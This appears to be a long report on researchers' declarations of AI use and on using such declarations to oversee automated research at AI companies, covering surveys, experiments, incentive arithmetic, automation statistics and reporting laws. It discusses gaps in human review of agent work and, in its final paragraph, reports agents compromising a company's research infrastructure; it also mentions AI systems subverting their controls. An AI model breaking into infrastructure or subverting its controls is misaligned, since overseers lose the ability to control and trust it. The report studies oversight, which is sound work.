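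Researchers say they declare AI use more often than counts of declarations suggest. Springer Nature and a partner surveyed more than 1,000 researchers in 2025, and Trivedi, Matricardi and Kaindl (2026), in *Researchers embrace AI. The disclosure gap is the challenge*, report that 39% said they always disclosed their AI use and a third said they never had. In medicine, 70% said they always did. According to AlFayyad and colleagues, 28% to 76% of researchers use AI, depending on the survey. If AI had helped with even 28% of the BMJ manuscripts and 70% of those authors had declared it, about 20% of the manuscripts would have had a declaration, but only 5.7% did. Some authors who didn't declare may have thought that polishing didn't count, but others must have overestimated how often they declared their use.

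In *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, Bradford reports that Alex Glynn, who works on research literacy at the University of Louisville, compares undeclared AI use to an undeclared conflict of interest and calls it "a lie". That is fair to the Oxford respondent who conceals their AI use, but harsh on an author who let a chatbot smooth a paragraph and thought an exemption for "light editing" covered it. Glynn would abolish such exemptions to remove that excuse.

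### Whether declaring does any harm

The best-known evidence that declaring AI use lowers trust comes from Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, who ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people. Participants judged, for example, a professor who had used AI for grading or a firm that had used it in its advertisements. In every experiment, participants trusted the user less when the user admitted to using AI. According to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), trust fell by 16% among the professor's students, 18% among the firm's investors, and 20% among a graphic designer's clients.

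Trust still fell when people said that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had checked it. It fell most when someone else exposed the AI use. None of the three examples is a scientific paper, though, and students have a reason to object to software marking their essays that doesn't apply to a journal's readers.

The amount of detail also matters. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) reports an experiment in which news readers' trust fell after detailed disclosures but not after one-line ones, though about two thirds of the participants preferred the detailed kind. If reviewers react the same way, the specific declarations that help them most will also reduce their trust the most.

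Readers of research may be more forgiving. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed 69 people with a background in machine learning three abstracts for each paper: the original, a version edited by a model, and one the model wrote from the full text. Half of the participants were told which was which, and the others had to guess. Participants rated the abstracts from −2 to +2.

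Participants who knew how each abstract was written rated the edited abstracts highest for clarity, at 1.38, compared with 1.04 for the model's own and 0.98 for the originals, though the differences were not statistically significant. Of these participants, 55% chose the edited version as their favourite. They also rated all three kinds more highly than did the participants who had to guess, who spent their effort looking for signs of AI.

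That is encouraging for anyone who polishes an abstract with AI, but the participants were not deciding whether to accept or reject a paper. All of them had used language models, and they were told about the AI by the experimenters, not the authors. The comparison also did not cover papers in which AI did the analysis.

Leysen and colleagues studied that case using AI reviewers. They took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027 and changed only the statement on AI use. Six AI systems then rated the versions, producing 23,652 reviews. The table shows the range of average changes in rating, on ICLR's scale of 0 to 10, compared with the same paper with a statement that no AI was used.

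| What the statement reported | Change in rating | Significant for |
|---|---|---|
| Help with writing | −0.07 to +0.13 | No reviewer |
| AI-written code | −0.03 to +0.09 | No reviewer |
| Help with the research | −0.05 to +0.05 | No reviewer |
| An agent ran the experiments and drafted the paper | −0.48 to +0.03 | Three of six |
| AI did everything | −4.12 to −0.22 | All six |

The average penalty for using an agent is at most half a point, but it can decide a close case. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference in which one AI reviewer rated every paper and the best 27.4% were accepted. They then changed the statement of one accepted paper at a time to report agent use. With the reviewers that penalised agents significantly, 8 to 18 of every 100 accepted papers were rejected as a result, on top of those that a second review would have rejected anyway. The comparison assumes that every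 rival paper reports no AI use, but all 160 real statements reported some.

Most of the real statements describe AI as having "assisted" the authors, which fits almost any share of the work. For the example paper, it would be true to write either that AI helped with the code or that an agent wrote 1,800 of the 2,000 lines. If an AI reviewer penalises the use of agents, authors have a reason to choose the first statement, which is much less useful.

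Leysen and colleagues know of no study that has run the same test on human reviewers. They cite an analysis of real peer reviews in which people gave lower ratings to weak papers that contained detected AI text, but not to strong ones. The fear of declaring is therefore partly justified. People trust each other less after an admission of AI use, and some AI reviewers penalise agents, but there is no good evidence that declaring help with the English hurts a sound paper.

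### Second-language and disabled authors

Any penalty for declaring AI use would fall more often on authors in countries without an English-speaking majority. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 72% of papers from those countries had AI help with the writing, compared with 37% from English-speaking countries. If everyone who had this help declared it and lost three percentage points of acceptance chance, the average loss across all papers would be 2.2 points in the first group and 1.1 points in the second.

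Avoiding AI also carries risks. Matsubara points out that authors may fear a lower score for a polished manuscript with a declaration, but may also fear that a journal will ask why they didn't use AI if their English is awkward. Awkward English can itself look like AI writing. One of Akpinar and colleagues' participants thought a non-English speaker had written a human-written abstract, then decided that a model might have written it.

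Declaring AI use can also reveal an author's disability, which she may want to keep private. In Oxford's survey, 68% of researchers agreed that AI tools can reduce accessibility barriers. Elsevier's exemption for specialist assistive technology helps someone who dictates a paper with dedicated software. It may not help an author with dyslexia who uses an ordinary chatbot to reorganise her sentences, because a chatbot is not specialist technology.

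Exempting the task for everyone, as PLOS does with rephrasing, would be simpler. Authors who have dyslexia or write in a second language would then have nothing to declare or explain. Hosseini and colleagues' proposal, an optional box that stays hidden until publication, would protect them less, since they may not want readers to know either.

None of this should excuse authors from declaring AI's part in the analysis. A researcher who needs help with English or typing can still report that a model screened the abstracts, and their readers need to know that as much as any other readers do.

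### What happens to people who don't declare

Penalties for undeclared AI use range from a request for a correction to the loss of a career. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which revised its retraction guidelines in 2025, treats retraction as a way to correct the literature and not as a punishment. On that principle, an editor who finds undeclared AI polishing in a sound article should add the missing statement, and should retract an article only if the AI's errors make its findings unreliable. Glynn wants publishers to act faster in retracting papers that clearly used AI improperly.

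Conferences and preprint servers can act before publication, as ICLR threatens to. But ICML's rejection of 497 papers and arXiv's one-year ban both punish something other than a failure to declare. The ICML authors had broken the conference's rules as reviewers, and arXiv's ban is for invented references and other obviously AI-generated content, as Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) reported.

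Severe penalties need strong evidence, and universities don't always have it. Akpinar and colleagues report that the University of Minnesota expelled a doctoral student in early 2025 after accusing him of writing exam answers with a language model. Faculty members had noticed that parts of his answers resembled ChatGPT's in style and structure. The student said he had used AI only to check his grammar. We can't tell from style alone which account is true, given the evidence on edited text in the previous section.

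### When silence pays

An author who thinks only of getting a paper accepted would compare the cost of declaring with the expected cost of silence. Let *C* be what a declaration costs, *S* the cost of being caught without one, and *p* the chance of being caught. Declaring pays when

*p* × *S* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*S*.

Suppose that declaring AI use lowers the chance of acceptance by 3 percentage points, and being caught not declaring it lowers the chance by 30. Declaring then gives the better chance of acceptance only if the chance of being caught is above 3/30, or 10%. Not declaring lowers the chance of acceptance by 1.5 points on average if the chance of being caught is 5%, and by 6 points if it is 20%.

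These numbers are invented, but the simulation by Leysen and colleagues gives similar ones for authors who used an agent. The conference accepts 27.4% of papers, and declaring reduces the chance of acceptance by 8% to 18% of that figure, or about 2 to 5 points for an author who doesn't know in advance how good the paper is. If being caught means certain rejection, an author who is caught loses all 27.4 points. Authors are therefore better off declaring when the chance of being caught is above 8% to 18%, depending on the reviewer. For help with writing or code, the simulated loss from declaring would be close to zero, so even a small risk of being caught should make declaring the better choice.

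Authors who hide their AI use are caught only if someone notices it, an editor follows it up, and the editor establishes that they broke a rule. Suppose the chances of these steps are 90%, 25% and 30%. The overall chance is then about 7%, and authors are better off not declaring. A detector that noticed 99% of cases would raise the overall chance only to 7.4%. If editors followed up half of the flags instead of a quarter, it would be 13.5%, and authors would be better off declaring. Journals that want more declarations should probably spend less on detectors and more on asking authors questions.

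Rejection is also a weak threat to people who submit poor papers. A paper with a 5% chance of acceptance can lose only 5 percentage points, so if declaring lowers that chance by 3 points, the chance of discovery would have to exceed 60% for declaring to be the better choice. A one-year ban works better on these authors. Someone who would have submitted ten such papers during the year loses 50 points in total, which lowers the threshold to 6%.

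Where a rule forbids AI use altogether, declaring it triggers the penalty, so *C* equals *S* and people do no better by declaring, however likely they are to be caught. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) makes this point about peer review, where reviewers who have used AI in breach of a ban cannot admit it. Perlis and colleagues suggest this is why very few reviewers at JAMA Network journals declared AI use.

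The calculation leaves out conscience, and many people declare AI use when silence would be safer. It also assumes a single author. *AI and the research assistant* models a team that shares the stigma of a declaration while each member bears the full personal burden of keeping quiet, which predicts more declarations from larger teams. In the raw data, however, economists who wrote alone declared most often. *Authors self-disclosed use of artificial intelligence in research submissions* also found slightly lower odds of a declaration with each extra author at the BMJ journals. The person who fills in the form for a large team may not know whether the others used AI.

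### Comparing the remedies

Journals can change the calculation by reducing the loss from declaring, making silence riskier or narrowing the rule. The table starts from the invented losses of 3 and 30 points and shows how each remedy might change them. The new figures are also guesses, but they show the direction of each remedy's effect.

| Remedy | Cost of declaring | Cost of being caught | Discovery chance needed |
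|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3 | 30 | 10% |
| Hide declarations from reviewers | 1 | 30 | 3% |
| Require a null declaration | 3 | 45 | 7% |
| Amnesty even after an editor asks | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| Narrower threshold | 5 | 30 | 17% |

A compulsory null declaration makes silence riskier because it turns an omission into a false statement. It may also reduce the disadvantage of declaring, an effect not included in the table. When only some authors declare, reviewers compare their papers with others that seem free of AI, which puts honest authors at a disadvantage. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* likens this to a market in which buyers can't tell good products from bad, and concludes that voluntary disclosure won't settle into a workable standard. If every paper has a statement and nearly all report some AI use, as at ICLR, that disadvantage mostly disappears.

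An amnesty is useful for papers already in print, whose authors may have misunderstood an early rule. A journal could let them add a statement by a fixed date without penalty. If the amnesty still applies after an editor has started asking questions, it encourages authors to wait and declare only if someone notices, since they face no penalty either way.

If only serious use must be declared, most authors, including many who write in a second language, will have nothing to declare. But each remaining declaration would stand out more and might do its author more harm. Glynn's alternative, which has no exemptions, is easier to enforce but brings back large numbers of routine statements.

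Hiding declarations from reviewers gives authors the most protection, and Leysen and colleagues suggest that conferences consider hiding them from AI reviewers. This does almost no harm when AI helped with the language, but when it was used in the research, reviewers lose a warning that could help them check the work. An editor could avoid this by telling reviewers what had not been fully checked, without saying who or what did the work. For the example paper, reviewers would learn that 3,600 of the 4,000 screening decisions had no second reader and that nobody had read every line of the analysis code. They would know where to look and have less reason to mark the paper down merely because AI had been involved.

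## Using declarations to oversee automated research and engineering

AI companies now face every day a larger version of the job editors do when they tell reviewers what nobody has checked. At OpenAI, agents run for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, or about 46 hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A researcher who spent her whole eight-hour day reviewing that work would have about ten minutes for each hour of it. Managers, safety teams and outside auditors therefore have to choose what to review, and declarations could help them choose.

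*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it, for example by reviewing AI output for errors. It calls the difference between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it achieves the "oversight gap". Automation could narrow this gap, because agents leave fuller logs than people do and free researchers to spend more time on review. It could also widen the gap, because agents produce more work that needs review, and researchers who stop doing the work themselves may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes.

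At Anthropic, human review has already become a bottleneck. According to *When AI builds itself*, the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but they are a fair measure of how much reviewers must read. Even if engineers doubled the time they spent on review, each line would get a quarter as much attention as before.

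### What an overseer needs to know

An overseer needs to know which decisions no person made, what people or software checked and how, which model did the work (in case someone later finds a fault in it), and how fast automation is growing.

Decisions are the hardest part to declare. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent and found that people typically decide what to do, while Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it. Most of those decisions are harmless, but in the example paper the agent chose to drop incomplete records, which could have changed the result. People can't declare choices they didn't notice, but the agent can draft this part of the declaration by listing the choices its instructions left open, though it may omit some.

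The table tests five existing kinds of declaration against these needs.

| Declaration | Decisions no person made | Checks | Model | Growth of automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkbox, as at GitLab | No | No | No | Yes, if everyone answers |
| Linux tag, April to July 2026 | No | No | Yes | Understated, because many ignored it |
| Three-level label, as at Kornia | Roughly | No | No | Yes |
| Adequate declaration for the example paper | Some | Yes | Yes, except for the coding agent | Hard to count |
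| A company's share of AI-written code | No | No | No | Yes |

Declarations that describe a single piece of work well are hard to add up across many, so a large organisation probably needs both a few fixed fields that software can count and a sentence or two for the next reviewer.

### How a yes-or-no label loses value

Information theory, the mathematical study of communication, measures in bits how much people learn from a message. One bit is what they learn from the result of a fair coin toss. If a share *p* of items has an accurate "AI used" label and the rest have none, readers learn on average

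−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*) bits

from checking whether an item has the label. When half of all items have it, the result is 1 bit, the most that any yes-or-no label can carry. When 95% have it, the result is 0.95 × 0.07 + 0.05 × 4.32, or about 0.29 bits, because readers could nearly always have guessed the answer.

| Share with AI use | Example | Bits per item |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | GitHub pull requests that agents started, March 2026 | 0.66 |
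| 40% | The same, September 2026 | 0.97 |
| 89% | Biomedical papers with signs of AI-assisted writing, December 2025 | 0.50 |
| 95% | | 0.29 |
| 99.4% | Sampled ICLR 2027 submissions whose authors reported AI help | 0.05 |

On GitHub, a label for agents' first drafts became more informative during 2026, but it will become less informative if the share of first drafts written by agents passes 50% and keeps rising. This has already happened in biomedical writing.

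Asking people to label work done without AI doesn't change the average information per item. If 95% of items involve AI, each "no AI" label provides about 4.3 bits because it is surprising, but only one item in twenty has one, and the average is still 0.29 bits. The label can still help a maintainer like Bergmann, who wants to find the few people who wrote their own code.

These figures assume that every label is true, and they measure only what readers learn about AI use. If AI-assisted work has no more mistakes than other work, even a label that gives a full bit of information won't help a reviewer find mistakes.

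### Declaring that nobody checked

Suppose a company merges 1,000 code changes in a month. AI helped with 950 of them, and 200 of those were merged without anyone reading them. Serious defects are in 10% of the unread changes and 3% of the other 800. A safety team has time to examine 100 changes closely enough to find every defect in them.

| How the team chooses its 100 changes | Defective changes found, on average |
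|---|---|
| At random | 4.4 |
| At random from those labelled "AI used" | 4.5 |
| From those labelled "no person has read this" | 10 |
| The same, but only 20 of the 200 have the label, and the team picks the other 80 at random | 5.4 |

The rates are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them much. Once nearly every change involves AI, choosing which changes to check by AI use is hardly better than choosing at random, whereas choosing those that lack review more than doubles the number of defects found. Even if nine in ten authors don't declare their unread changes, the team finds slightly more defects than it would with the AI label. Australia's Department of Finance already uses missing expert review as one trigger for declaration.

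People are probably more willing to admit that they used an agent than that they didn't read its work. A company can partly avoid this problem by having software record who opened and approved each change, but a reviewer can approve a change without reading it.

Human oversight also seems to decrease as tasks become more complex. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* covers an Anthropic study of tool calls, the individual actions an agent takes, such as editing a file or running a command. The study found some human oversight in 87% of calls for simple tasks, such as changing one line of code, and in 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler. The lower figure doesn't prove neglect, because a person may sensibly let an agent run and check the result at the end. An overseer should therefore ask how someone checked the final product,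 as well as whether a person was present.

### Declaring how far the agent worked alone

Labels that record the level of autonomy restore some of the information that a yes-or-no label loses. If 5% of changes are human-written, 45% AI-assisted and 50% AI-generated, a three-level label carries about 1.23 bits, more than four times the 0.29 bits of a yes-or-no label. But the larger figure holds only if everyone grades changes the same way, and three projects gave the example patch three different labels.

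Anthropic measures its own automation in levels. A task counts as led by Claude if the model completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Claude supplies some of the ratings. An outsider would want people to regrade a random sample to check whether Claude's ratings are biased in its favor and how much human graders disagree.

Some organisations limit autonomy instead of measuring it. Hora and colleagues counted 188 measures that open-source projects take against low-quality AI contributions. About 26 of these measures ban fully autonomous agents, while about 91 involve closing poor pull requests quickly. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group that evaluates AI, makes non-use the default for its members and rules out heavy use in its *AIAL Statement on Generative AI and Scientific Integrity* (2026). One of its reasons is that the more a model contributes to a piece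 of writing, the harder it is to establish what the researcher contributed. If that is right, people's accounts of their own contributions are least reliable at the highest levels of autonomy, which overseers most want to know about.

### Tracing a fault to its source

Suppose engineers discover that one version of a model mishandles dates, and that this version wrote 5% of the 20,000 changes their company merged last year. If every change records the model version, they need to search only 1,000 changes instead of all 20,000. The Linux kernel project lost this advantage when it removed model names from its tag for declaring AI use, but the loss was small because few changes had the tag.

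Software can record the model version more reliably than people can, because an agent's user may not know which model it ran that day or that it passed part of the job to other agents. A company with unreleased models can keep the record private. None of the kernel developers' objections, such as that naming a tool gives it free advertising, applies to a field that only the company's staff see.

Tracing an error can require a record of which results depend on which, as well as the name of the model that produced them. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model. The next day, according to The Rundown AI, it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised fourteen others. All the results came from the same internal model, so its name would not have helped anyone find the affected papers.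 Mathematicians already record such dependencies in their citations and formal proofs. An organisation whose agents build on one another's experiments needs the same kind of record.

### Checks that don't depend on who did the work

Tests, replication and machine-checked proofs work the same way whether a person or an agent did the work, and AI is making some of them much easier. In one standard benchmark, a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic reports that models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and almost always fifteen months later. A journal could now have a model rerun the code of every submission.

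Rerunning the example paper's analysis would show whether the published numbers follow from the code and data. It would not find the studies the model wrongly excluded, because they were never in the data. Tests that an agent writes for its own code have a similar weakness, since an agent that misunderstood the task will probably test for the wrong thing.

Invented references are a clearer case for checking everything. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* cites an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers in which invented references rose from one for every 2,828 papers in 2023 to one for every 277 in early 2026. A publisher can look up every reference automatically, without asking who compiled the list.

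Anthropic has a version of Claude review every proposed change to its code before anyone merges it. The company tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its chatbot site. This is useful because people had let all of those bugs through, but the reviewer would still have missed most of them.

A model may also miss the mistakes that another model is likely to make. The same paper cites research that tested leading models from four companies on chemistry and physics and found that their errors were strongly correlated, at above 0.8 for pairs of models, where 1 would mean they always erred together. A check by another company's model may therefore be less independent than it looks. An overseer told that two reviewers approved a change should ask whether either was a person.

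### Whether labels lead to better review

There is little direct evidence that reviewers examine labelled work more carefully, and the available studies mostly measure opinions of the work. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* cites a finding that revealing AI help lowered the perceived quality of medical manuscripts by 0.32 points on a five-point scale, and Leysen and colleagues found that some AI reviewers mark down papers whose experiments an agent ran. A reviewer can lower a rating without finding any errors, so a better study would plant known errors in code or papers, label a random half of the submissions as AI-written, and count the errors reviewers find in each half.

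Evidence on defects is easier to find but comes largely from companies that sell the models. Anthropic's staff do not fully agree about the quality of Claude's code, but many think it was worse than their colleagues' code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. The company also reports that staff correct Claude or take over from it less often than a year earlier. On its most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Another copy of Claude judged the successes, and engineers' opinions of their employer's product are also weak evidence, so these results are a better guide to the trend than to the level.

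At OpenAI, coding agents' reliability depends heavily on the task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. A label that names only the tool would not distinguish these tasks. A team that knew the task could check the code about three and a half times as hard as the monitoring, because agents fail an estimated 75% of the time on the code and 21% on the monitoring. This roughly assumes that failures at either task do equal harm.

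### How much of their research AI companies automate

OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures on their own automation in the autumn of 2026.

| Company | What it measured | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delegated tasks of two to four human hours that agents completed unaided | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| OpenAI | The same, for tasks of four to eight hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
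| Anthropic | AI research and development work that Claude led | Under 1% (February) | 26% (August) |

The two companies' percentages are not comparable. OpenAI's are shares of the tasks its researchers chose to give to agents, while Anthropic's is a share of all its AI research and development, weighted by how long the work takes people.

OpenAI's success rate can rise even while automation falls. Suppose researchers have 100 equal tasks and give 40 to agents, which complete 46% of them, or about 18. If the researchers then learn to delegate only the 20 easiest tasks and the agents complete 80% of those, the success rate is higher but the agents finish only 16 tasks. OpenAI acknowledges that its mix of tasks changed, so better models and better delegation may both have raised the rate.

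Succeeding without human help is also a stricter standard than succeeding with it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. It also reports that agents are doing more of every kind of research work, though high-level planning is still a tiny part of their output.

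The figure for planning is the most important to track, because it shows who is deciding what to build. When asked about particular ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's researchers credited people. But they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. A company that reported only success rates could miss this change, because the rates could be the same in both years.

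Outsiders have had limited success in checking the companies' accounts. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Rundown AI, METR measured the company's progress on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, and thought AI help probably explained most of the increase. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

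In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and found its conclusion inadequately supported, partly because a staff survey was too small and coarse to provide much evidence about the risk. Anthropic later polled 130 research staff, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the newest model as with none. This poll has some of the same weaknesses, and Anthropic itself thinks the true gain was lower.

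Tests are also becoming less useful for tracking growth in models' abilities, because once models nearly always pass a test, later improvements no longer show up in the score. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that abilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

Outsiders can also measure agents' work in public code. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) counted 136.1 million GitHub commits and pull requests labelled as an agent's work by 28 August and 225.8 million by 1 December, a rise of 66% in three months. Some of that rise may come from changed settings, because the count includes only work that agents or their users labelled. The count also mixes units, using pull requests for Codex but individual commits for another agent. And it excludes the private code of the companies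 whose automation matters most.

### Proposals and laws on reporting

Both companies want regular public reporting, at least in principle. OpenAI's September report states that companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures: how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee agents' actions, and how the company divides its computing power. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's view that computing power is among the most verifiable of these inputs. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor the measures.

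Chan and colleagues go further and propose 14 measures for companies, governments and outside researchers. Two of them correspond closely to what a good declaration contains: how often a company uses AI in high-stakes decisions, and how many defects people later find in work that had passed review. A rise in both at once would be a serious warning. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for the more sensitive measures, including incidents in which AI systems subvert their instructions or controls, and publish only industry-wide totals. Counting the defects that review missed would take the most effort, but it is the measure that shows whether the oversight worked.

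Existing laws require much less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities signatories should consider when identifying serious risks.

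California's rule on internal use comes closest to what an overseer needs, but it covers a company's assessment of the risk, not how much work agents do or what share of it people check. The European code covers what a model can do, which doesn't show how much a company uses it. None of these rules requires a company to publish how much of its research AI leads. At Anthropic, that share rose from under 1% to 26% while California's SB 53 was in force, and the public knows this only because Anthropic chose to publish it.

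The simplest way to fill this gap would be a standard quarterly table showing the share of research work led by AI, the share of merged changes that no person read, and the defects found later in each group. Companies would need an agreed definition of "led" and an auditor to regrade a sample, or the numbers would be as hard to compare as the current ones.

### The case against relying on declarations

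Critics of declarations can argue that an overseer should spend her time verifying the work. Labels become less informative as AI use spreads, careless and dishonest people don't write them, and a form full of reassuring answers may make the overseer less likely to look at the code. If the tests are good, she doesn't need to know who wrote the code. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* makes a similar argument about science. Chess players may not use computers because the game tests unaided thinking, but science exists to produce knowledge, so better results matter more than the method.

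The paper accepts this only in part. If nobody can reconstruct how a result came about, nobody can confirm that it came from a sound and repeatable process. Universities also use past work to predict what a person will be able to do, and they can't do this without knowing which part of the work that person did. Companies have a similar problem when something breaks. One Anthropic employee, quoted by the company, described days when everything fails and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." The code may have passed every test until then, but the tests would not have shown that the engineer no longer understood it.

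Verification also takes time, and overseers can't check everything equally. Spending ten minutes on each hour of agent work is enough only if they know which work to check. This is the best argument for declarations, but it supports only those that describe missing checks, open decisions and the kind of task. A box marked "AI used" wouldn't help overseers choose what to check if everyone in the organisation would tick it.

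Declarations can't replace monitoring, however, because people can declare only what they know. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down its model-training service, restored it under tighter restrictions, and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. A researcher who had honestly described her agents' tasks could not have declared a break-in she hadn't noticed. Investigators of such an incident need to know which agents were running, which model each one used and who started them, and they can find out much faster if software recorded those facts at the time.
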